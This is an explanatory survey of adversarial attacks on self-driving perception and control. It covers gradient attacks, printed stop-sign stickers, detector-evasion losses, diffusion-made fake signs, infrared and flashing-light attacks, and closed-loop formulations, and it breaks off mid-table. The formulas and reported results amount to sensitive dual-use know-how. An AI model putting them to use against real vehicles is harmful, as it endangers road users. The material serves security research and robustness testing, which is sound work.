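# Adversarial attacks on self-driving perception and vision-based control

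## How a camera-guided vehicle turns images into motion, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The alteration, called a perturbation, can be made to the pixels of an image file or to an object in front of the camera. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. A car that steers by camera uses similar models, but software then converts their outputs into a path, and the path into steering and braking. The car's movement changes what the camera records next.

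An attack on such a car can therefore be scored by the model's output or by what the car does on the road. In a static-image attack, the attacker optimises and scores the attack on a fixed set of images. A control attack is scored by the motion it causes, such as a lane departure, an unneeded stop or a collision.

### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

The traditional driving system is a chain of modules. Cameras and other sensors record the surroundings, and software filters, synchronises and calibrates the recordings (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*). Perception models then find the objects in each frame, usually as labelled boxes (detection), and link the boxes from frame to frame to estimate each object's position and speed (tracking). A planner uses these estimates to choose a path. A controller computes the commands that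 keep the car on that path, and actuators turn the wheels and apply the brakes.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator, for driving research. It came with a small version of this chain. The simulator renders a town, sends sensor readings to the driving software, and moves the car according to the steering, throttle and brake commands it receives back.

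In their modular driver, a network assigns every pixel of the frame to one of five categories: road, sidewalk, lane marking, dynamic object or miscellaneous static object. The software uses these labels to estimate the car's lane and an obstacle mask covering pedestrians, vehicles and other hazards. The planner is a set of hand-written rules with five states, including road-following and hazard-stop. It produces waypoints, which are positions the car should reach in the near future, and the controller turns them into commands.

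When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the network labels the pedestrian's pixels "dynamic object", the mask covers them, the planner switches to hazard-stop, and the controller brakes. If a perturbation makes the network label those pixels "road", the later modules have no other source of information about the pedestrian. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave their driver no detailed map, so its local planning depends completely on the layout that perception estimates.

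The controller in that system is a PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative). It works from an error e, for instance the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the next aim point. It adds up three terms, which depend on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change:

u = P · e + I · ∫e dt + D · de/dt

Take an aim point 3 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the left, which makes e about 0.067 radians. With invented gains of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, an accumulated error of 0.05, and an error of 0.047 a tenth of a second earlier, the line becomes:

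u = 1.2 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.067 − 0.047) / 0.1 ≈ 0.12

If 1 stands for full lock, the car steers 12% of the way to the left.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the perception and planning modules with a single network. Some of these networks also replace the controller. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one on about 14 hours of human driving to map a camera image and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection" directly to steering, throttle and brake. Other networks output waypoints for a separate controller to follow. *TransFuser* (2022) combines camera images with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, to predict waypoints on a bird's-eye view of the road. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022), which uses the same network, describes how it predicts each waypoint as a displacement from the previous one, starting at the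 car's position. One PID controller uses the waypoints to set the steering, and another uses them to set throttle and brake. An error in the first displacement therefore also shifts every later waypoint, unless later displacements cancel it.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the controller uses the list of waypoints. *LeTFuser* (2023), a lighter model of the same family, averages the first two waypoints to get its next aim point, so a perturbation that moves only the third does not change the aim point. If a perturbation moved the first two waypoints 0.3 metres further left, the aim point in the worked example would lie 0.5 metres to the left and the command would jump from 0.12 to about 0.34. Nearly half of that jump comes from the derivative term. That part disappears on the next frame if the error stays the same, and changes sign if the waypoints return to their earlier positions.

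The effect of one bad frame depends partly on how it changes the frames that follow, and only some tests capture this. In an open-loop test, the experimenter runs the model on recorded frames and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Frame 11 is the same picture whatever the model returned for frame 10. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the vehicle and so change what the camera sees next. At 20 km/h, the cruising speed that Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose, a car whose heading is off by two degrees is about 19 centimetres off its line after one second, and its camera records the road from a different position. The model may then steer back, or the perturbed object may fill more of the picture and enlarge the error, but an open-loop test can't show either effect. A closed-loop test can also use different measures. CARLA, for example, logs collisions and the share of the car's footprint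 that lies on a sidewalk or in the wrong lane.

### The static problem

Altered inputs that fool learned classifiers predate modern neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs for deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for them and a single-step method for generating them.

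Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Most later work turns the problem round, fixing a maximum size and looking for the most damaging perturbation within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version the common framework for attacks and defences:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

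Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the model and δ the perturbation. The loss L measures how wrong the model is. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so the loss rises as that probability falls. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and ε, the attacker's budget, is the largest size allowed. Under the most common choice, the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. The formula covers one image and one label and has no term for the next frame, so attacks on a moving vehicle need a different formula.

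The one-step method follows from a linear approximation, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out in a survey. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. For a small perturbation,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

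Each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, and the attacker can choose each one separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every pixel gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they set ε to 0.25. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits, even though the change is a quarter of the brightness range, because the originals are almost pure black and white.

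The linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many short steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ)), starting from x₀ = x

Here gₖ is the gradient at the current image xₖ, α is the step size, and Clip moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, back to the limit. The experiments changed each pixel by 1 brightness level out of 255 per step and used 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels. On 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection, the single-step method halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier with a budget of 2 levels, and larger budgets of up to 32 levels reduced it little further. The iterated method fooled the classifier more often with much finer changes.

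Mądry and colleagues studied the iterated form, known more generally as projected gradient descent (PGD), starting it from random points within the budget. Across 100,000 restarts on a single image, the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations that raised the loss much further. The conjecture rests on experiments with small images, not a proof. Yan and Yin still called PGD the de facto gradient-based attack in 2025.

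### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easy to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "something else". Suppose the image has 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose also that the total for a clean image is +0.6.

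The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. This change is less than 3 levels out of 255, which is hard to see in a photograph. Changing each pixel lowers the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. There are 10,000 pixels, so the total falls by 1.0, from +0.6 to −0.4, and the answer changes.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, the contributions mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. Szegedy and colleagues observed the same contrast with handwritten digits. When they added noise until the digits were hardly readable, a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial versions with about a sixteenth of that distortion reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they targeted to 0%.

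Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with n pixels and weights of average size m, a change of up to ε per pixel can shift the total by as much as ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with the number of pixels, provided that the weights do not shrink as pixels are added. They argued that this makes deep networks vulnerable, because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train.

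The argument is exact for linear models and doubtful for deep ones. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument directly by computing where the linear pieces begin and end along a line through the input space. If the argument held, a clean image and its gradient-sign version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different ones, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. Counting boundaries does not measure how sharply the slope changes at each one, so the result weakens the argument more than the gradient-sign method, which needs only a gradient whose signs are mostly right.

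### Threat models

An attack's success rate means little unless we know the conditions the attacker worked under. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals.

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient g exactly. A black-box attacker can see only inputs and outputs. NIST distinguishes black-box attacks in which the model returns its confidence scores from those in which it returns only the final label. With scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and recording how the scores change. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences with white-box attacks, because a model that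 withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but not necessarily vice versa.

Sending a thousand queries to a stranger's car is much harder than sending them to a web service. A transfer attack avoids these queries because the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that this works, though unevenly. Among six models for handwritten digits, examples computed on one model caused error rates between 2% and 87.1% on another, depending on the pair.

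Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, developed an attack procedure based on transfer. They sent a small set of images to a remote classifier, recorded its labels, and trained a substitute model on them. They then made new images by changing the existing ones in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the remote classifier label them, and retrained the substitute. Adversarial examples computed on the substitute were then tested on the target, and a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. The attacker needs no knowledge of the target's internals, but must be able to get labels from it while building the substitute.

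The static problem fits a vehicle least well in what it assumes the attacker can do. The formula lets the attacker adjust every pixel by a small amount, which requires access to the image inside the computer. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that someone who can only change what stands in front of the camera lacks such fine control. Such an attacker may prefer an adversarial patch, which changes only one region of the image but can change it by any amount. A patch can be printed and placed in the scene, like stickers on a stop sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-perturbation threat models are "highly limited", but they argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That is plausible for a classifier, but for a vehicle the argument covers only the model's output and leaves open whether the planner and controller act on the error.

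Finally, the attacker's goal determines what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. Papernot and colleagues showed a picture of a stop sign that a network classified as a yield sign, and wrote that it could make a car "without failsafes" behave dangerously. The picture is a complete success if only the label is scored, but as an attack on control it succeeds only if the car fails to stop, which failsafes might prevent.

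Carlini and colleagues remark that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and the prominent real-world attacks that NIST discusses come from face recognition, phishing detection and malware classification. But the research is also useful for testing worst cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. A deliberate search may find the fault much sooner, and if a strong search fails, that is evidence that the fault won't occur by chance either.

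## Printed and projected attacks on sign classifiers and object detectors

A printed perturbation reaches the model through a camera. The printer gets some colours wrong, and the sign's size, angle and brightness in the picture change as the car approaches. The gradient methods described above compute a perturbation for one fixed grid of pixels, so it may no longer fool the model after these changes. Kurakin and colleagues had shown that printed adversarial examples could still fool a classifier, but they photographed the printouts from close by and roughly head-on.

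### The moving-camera objection

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, 2017) argued that a moving camera defeats such attacks. They computed perturbations against YOLO, a widely used object detector, using standard methods that included the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form. They printed the altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, so that the small prints looked about as large as a real sign a few metres away.

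From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected the stop sign in 65% of the photographs of unaltered prints, but in only 29% of those with the iterated perturbation. From 1.5 metres, the rates were 28% and 27%. The perturbation made almost no difference at that distance, but YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to show an effect.

That perturbation consisted of fine detail, which a camera with a fixed number of pixels blurs together at a distance. But distance does not weaken every attack. Perturbations computed on a sign classifier were coarser, and prints made with the fast gradient sign method lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Each perturbation seems to work best at a particular distance.

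Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the others. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still recognise the sign. This is an inference from the frames, because they drove the car themselves. They left open whether anyone could construct a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions.

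### Expectation over transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to do this for classifiers. Their method, expectation over transformations, looks for the change that works best on average over many views:

maximise E[log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))] over x′, with t drawn at random from T

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and y\* the wrong label the attacker wants. The attacker draws the transformation t, which might rotate, shrink or darken the image, from the distribution T, and E is the average over those draws. The distance d measures how different the two images look after the transformation, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises a visible difference.

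Because the attacker cannot average over every possible view, expectation over transformations draws a batch of random transformations at each step, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. As an invented example, suppose that brightening one spot on a sticker raises the log-probability of the wrong label at a rate of 3 in a close view and lowers it at a rate of 2 in each of two distant views. An attack computed on the close view alone would brighten the spot. The average over the three views is (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so expectation over transformations darkens it.

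Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs in this way, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and added noise. The Inception v3 classifier returned the target label 96.4% of the time on average.

The method also works for solid objects, because rendering can serve as the transformation. Each pixel in the rendered view is a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture, plus a constant, so the gradient can be computed with respect to the texture. The researchers added random camera noise, lighting and printing errors to the transformation, and had two objects 3D-printed in colour. The classifier labelled the printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only 2. It labelled the printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and classified it correctly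 in 10.

A perturbation generally has to be larger to survive more kinds of transformation, and the camera must also be able to record it. Attackers who target road signs therefore use visible posters and stickers, and try to make them look harmless.

### The mask and the printability score

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, developed a similar method for real road signs at about the same time. They called it Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2:

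minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)] over δ

The loss J falls as the classifier f becomes more confident in the attacker's label y\*. The average runs over pictures xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ shifts and turns the perturbation to match the sign's position in xᵢ. Athalye and colleagues generated all their training views by computer. Eykholt and colleagues also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, because they expected simulated views to miss some physical effects.

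The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros that sets where changes are allowed. It keeps the perturbation on the sign, since an attacker can't control the background. It can also give the perturbation an ordinary shape, such as a few rectangles that look like graffiti. To place the rectangles, the researchers first optimised the perturbation over the whole sign, using a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to favour a few concentrated changes. They then placed the mask over the areas where the changes had gathered and optimised again.

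NPS is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took from research on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances to all the colours that the printer can produce, and it adds up the results:

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p|, with the sum over colours p̂ in the perturbation and the product over printable colours p

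If a printer had only black (0) and white (1), a colour's score would be the product of its distances from the two. A mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a light grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. White would score 0 because its distance from white is zero. Minimising the score pushes the perturbation towards colours that the printer can reproduce accurately.

### What the stop-sign experiment measured

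Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN distinguishes 17 kinds of US road sign and was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The target label was a speed limit, 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN. Some attacks covered the whole sign with a printed poster, while others put stickers on a real stop sign.

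For the lab test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted a position toward the success rate only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly from there, which excluded ordinary errors. For the "drive-by" test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, began recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove past it at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign by hand and ran the classifier on the crop.

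| Perturbation | Classifier | Lab: chosen label | Drive-by: chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling words | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the successes were narrow. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers a probability of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". Cropping the pictures by hand also helped the attack. With semi-random cropping, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although they still caused misclassification in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

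The drive-by test was an open-loop test of a classifier, with a person driving the car. Like Lu and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to take a majority vote over frames, but they drew the opposite conclusion, that an attack that succeeds in most frames would win the vote. Neither group used such a vote to control a vehicle.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the stop-sign experiment (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. Both detectors recognized the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

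A car has to find a road sign before it can classify it, and Lu and colleagues argued that careful cropping is a poor substitute for that step. Cropping and resizing turn both a 20-pixel-wide sign and a 200-pixel-wide sign into a 32-by-32 picture. As the car approaches, the classifier receives nearly the same picture throughout, with less detail when the sign is far away. A detector processes the whole frame, in which the sign grows and moves.

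Detectors also place their boxes inaccurately. A box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still pass, since the overlap is then 2/3 of a box and the combined area is 4/3. A sticker can therefore appear in many positions relative to the box, and the perturbation has to work in all of them. The detector may also use the sign's surroundings, which the attacker has not changed.

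Object detectors are also harder to fool than classifiers because they have more outputs. To fool a classifier, an attacker only needs to make one wrong label more probable than the right one. YOLO v2 divides the frame into 19 × 19 cells and predicts 5 boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. Each box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push the sign's score below the detection threshold in every box, and the relevant boxes change as the sign moves across the frame.

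These arguments explain why a perturbation computed on a classifier might not carry over to a detector, but they do not show that a direct attack on a detector must fail. The July experiment had targeted YOLO directly, but it used methods that compute the perturbation for a single view. Lu and colleagues conceded that their attack wasted effort on parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. They claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical object that fools a detector.

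### Attacks computed on detectors

Two months later, some of the same researchers fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO with digital images and physical objects, but needed large perturbations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted expectation over transformations to Faster R-CNN and made the detector return a label the attacker chose.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, modified RP2 to make stop signs disappear from YOLO v2's output. They replaced the classifier's loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

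J = max P(stop sign in box b of cell s), over all cells s and boxes b

Lowering this maximum until it falls below the threshold removes every detection of the sign. Early versions failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the researchers placed and rotated it at random in each round of the optimisation. They also replaced the penalty on the perturbation's size with a smoothness term, the total variation:

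TV(δ) = Σ |δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The perturbations 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 each change two pixels by 1, but their total variations are 3 and 1. If a distant camera merges each pair of neighbours into one pixel, the first becomes a uniform 0.5, 0.5 and its pattern disappears, while the second becomes 0, 1. Eykholt and colleagues found that the smoother perturbations worked from farther away.

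The researchers tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. Each video began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and ended when the sign went out of view. They computed the perturbations on YOLO v2, then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to test whether the attack transferred. The percentages are the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
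|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These results disprove the general claim that a moving camera defeats printed attacks, but they support a weaker version of it. Success rates fell outdoors, and they fell most on the detector that the attacker had not used. The score also counts every frame without a detection as a success, even if the detector would have missed an unaltered sign. The researchers excluded such cases from their classifier experiment.

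The distance at which the detector misses the sign also matters. A car that travels at 20 mph and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres (33 feet) to stop, so it should already be braking when the sign is 30 feet away. Missed detections after that point may come too late to matter. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that they had attacked the detector in isolation and left open how the attack would affect a full control pipeline. Later studies, including *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), examined that question.

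The same group also made stickers that YOLO v2 detected as stop signs. The stickers worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, when placed on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet.

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) aimed, among other things, to make attacks work at longer range. They pointed out that an earlier attack worked only within 5 metres, which a moving car covers in less than half a second. They attacked YOLO v5, a later and more accurate version of the detector. They supplemented the usual random transformations with blur, which imitates camera shake, and reduced resolution, which imitates distance. They pasted the sign into street scenes at widths from 1% to 50% of the picture, but chose widths below 10% only a fifth of the time because the optimisation converged poorly on small signs.

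Jia and colleagues filmed more than 1,000 clips, totalling over 100,000 frames, at distances of up to 30 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees, in sun, under cloud and at night. They report that their attacks worked in these conditions and transferred to other detectors. They also drove a 2021 production car towards altered signs and fooled its sign recognition into missing and misreading signs. This test measured what the car recognised while a person drove.

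### Pictures from text-to-image models

Perturbations computed pixel by pixel tend to look like coloured noise, which may attract attention on a road. They also tend to overfit the model used to compute them, so they transfer poorly to other models. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems with a text-to-image diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt, to produce a picture. Their attack, DiffSign, optimises this process so that a detector labels the picture as a traffic sign, while people take it for a logo or graffiti. An attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

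An earlier attack of this kind, NDD, relied only on the prompt. Its images often contained a legible "STOP" or number, and 68% of participants in a user study mistook them for real signs. DiffSign masks parts of the prompt and adds a loss based on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to keep such features out. It also crops the image during optimisation to concentrate the changes on the main object rather than the background.

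The image generator's training data also limited the attack. In one comparison, the success rate was 82.2% for stop signs but only 14.6% for Chinese speed-limit signs, a category the generator had not learned. Ma and colleagues addressed this by letting the attacker supply a reference picture or a description of the style.

DiffSign's average success rate in physical tests across distances, angles, lighting conditions and kinds of sign was 83.3%, about 3.6 times that of NDD. Its success rate was 97% on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial vehicle brands, scored by what the systems recognised. Ma and colleagues also measured driving behaviour on PASS, a simulation platform for attacks on driving systems. DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the older attacks caused none. A false stop sign has an advantage over a hidden sign because it may need to last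 only until the planner accepts it, whereas an attacker hiding a sign must suppress it for most of the approach.

### Infrared light, pulsed light and stripes

Attackers can also perturb signs with light instead of print. Some driver-assistance cameras detect infrared light, which is invisible to people but helps the cameras at night. *Invisible Reflections*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, uses the reflection of an infrared laser on a traffic sign as the perturbation. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports success rates averaging over 90% for almost all of the camera positions tested around a sign lit with near-infrared light. The researchers also drove past a sign at 10 and 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away. They scored the label given to the sign and used the vehicle only to move the camera.

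Earlier infrared attacks used fixed patterns or continuous light, and often needed powerful lasers. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses an infrared display that spins so fast that its lights merge into a pattern. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it on when a target approaches. Like the earlier attacks, this one tries to change the label that a sign classifier returns.

Pulsed light can corrupt a camera's image before any recognition model receives it. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them. The merging assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violated this assumption with a light that flashes 120 times a second. Exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds are typical of some commercial sensors. If each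 flash is very short, the 50-millisecond exposure catches about six flashes, while the 0.8-millisecond exposure catches none about 90% of the time. The exposures then give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness, and the merged image may come out too dark or too bright.

Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of the same measured strength. Merging the exposures may not explain all of the darkening, because a camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, although only 1% of its frames darkened by 80%. In simulated daylight, the attack changed the picture's brightness by less than about 8%, even at the closest range.

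Domeke and colleagues also tested a parked car fitted with the comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. They placed the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half of its brightness in 23% of frames, but the area around a pedestrian became brighter and stood out more from the background. OpenPilot normally displayed a blocked path in red when an object was ahead, but under the flashing light it displayed no path. The researchers do not attribute this to a particular part of the software. Because the car stayed parked, the test cannot show whether it would have braked or driven on.

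Stripes can corrupt the measurement of distance. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, finds the same point in both, and computes its distance from the shift between them:

distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift

If two cameras are 0.12 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between their images. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It would then measure a shift of 15 or 5 pixels and place the car 8 or 24 metres away.

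University of Florida researchers found this weakness in both conventional stereo software and learned models (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). Ordinary objects such as fences can trigger it without an attacker. When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it. According to the university, the error was large enough to cause an automatic response such as braking. In its announcement, the university did not report success rates or say whether the car was driving itself and actually braked.

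## What changes when the attacked output steers a vehicle

Most of the experiments with stickers, posters and lights end with a wrong label, a missing box or a wrong distance. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) objected in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* that such tests use a static image or a fixed set of views and leave out how a car moves as it reacts to what it sees. They wanted attacks with a physical effect, such as a lane violation or a crash. Studying these attacks requires describing how the image, the driving software and the car's motion depend on one another.

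### The loop as equations

Let time run in steps, one per camera frame. The state sₜ contains the positions, headings and speeds of the car and everything around it, and p is the altered object, such as a sticker or a painted stretch of road. Three equations describe each step:

oₜ = R(sₜ, p)

uₜ = π(oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, uₜ)

R produces the image oₜ that the camera records from the car's current position. The policy π, which in a modular car includes perception, planning and control, turns that image into a command uₜ. F is the physics that moves the car. If the driving software remembers earlier frames, s must also include that memory. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz et al., 2022) describes driving in CARLA in nearly the same way, but its attacker changes the movements of other vehicles rather than the look of an object.

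The attacker chooses p to maximise a score J(s₀, s₁, …, s_T), for instance the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane. The object stays the same for the whole drive. (An attacker who can alter every image separately faces a different problem, which researchers on reinforcement learning call a state-adversarial decision process.)

To improve p by gradient, the attacker needs to know how a small change in p changes the car's state. The chain rule gives

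dsₜ₊₁/dp = ∂F/∂s · dsₜ/dp + ∂F/∂u · ∂π/∂o · (∂R/∂p + ∂R/∂s · dsₜ/dp)

Inside the brackets, ∂R/∂p is the change in the image when the object changes and the camera stays where it is. Multiplying it by ∂π/∂o gives the change in the command, and a static-image attack on a steering network would use this product. The other term in the brackets, ∂R/∂s · dsₜ/dp, is absent from a static-image attack. It is the change in the image that results from the camera's new position, because the attack has already moved the car by dsₜ/dp. The term outside the brackets, ∂F/∂s · dsₜ/dp, carries the existing displacement forward, so a car that points slightly left keeps moving left even if the current image is harmless.

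Expectation over transformations optimizes a perturbation over a distribution of views that the attacker chooses in advance. It therefore doesn't account for how changing the perturbation changes the views the camera will record when the attacked output steers the vehicle.

An invented example shows how much the missing term can matter. Suppose the state is just the car's distance s from the lane centre. The altered object pushes the car 0.1 metres to the left per frame, and the policy corrects a fraction k of the distance it sees:

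sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − k·sₜ + 0.1

An open-loop test on frames recorded from the lane centre measures a push of 0.1 metres per frame, whatever the value of k, the fraction of the car's offset that the policy corrects in each frame. In closed loop, a car with k = 0.2 is 0.45 metres off centre after ten frames and never drifts beyond 0.5 metres, where the correction cancels the push. With k = 0, the car is 1 metre off after ten frames. If the perturbation also makes the policy steer an off-centre car further from the centre, so that k = −0.2, the car is 2.6 metres off after ten frames.

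### A direct comparison

*Adv3D* (Sarva, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether attacks computed without this feedback still work when the car can react. The driving systems used LiDAR instead of cameras, so the attacks altered the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead rather than its colours, and kept it within the range of real vehicle shapes. The researchers searched for harmful shapes in 100 recorded highway scenes. The self-driving car followed its recorded path in the open-loop search, while the driving software controlled it in the closed-loop search. Both searches maximised the same sum over time of detection errors, errors in predicting other vehicles' paths, and uncomfortable planned manoeuvres.

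The researchers then tested all the shapes with the software in control. In the table, a higher perception score is better. Jerk is the rate at which the car's acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed, and higher values mean a rougher ride.

| Shape of the vehicle ahead | System A: perception score | System A: jerk | System B: perception score | System B: jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
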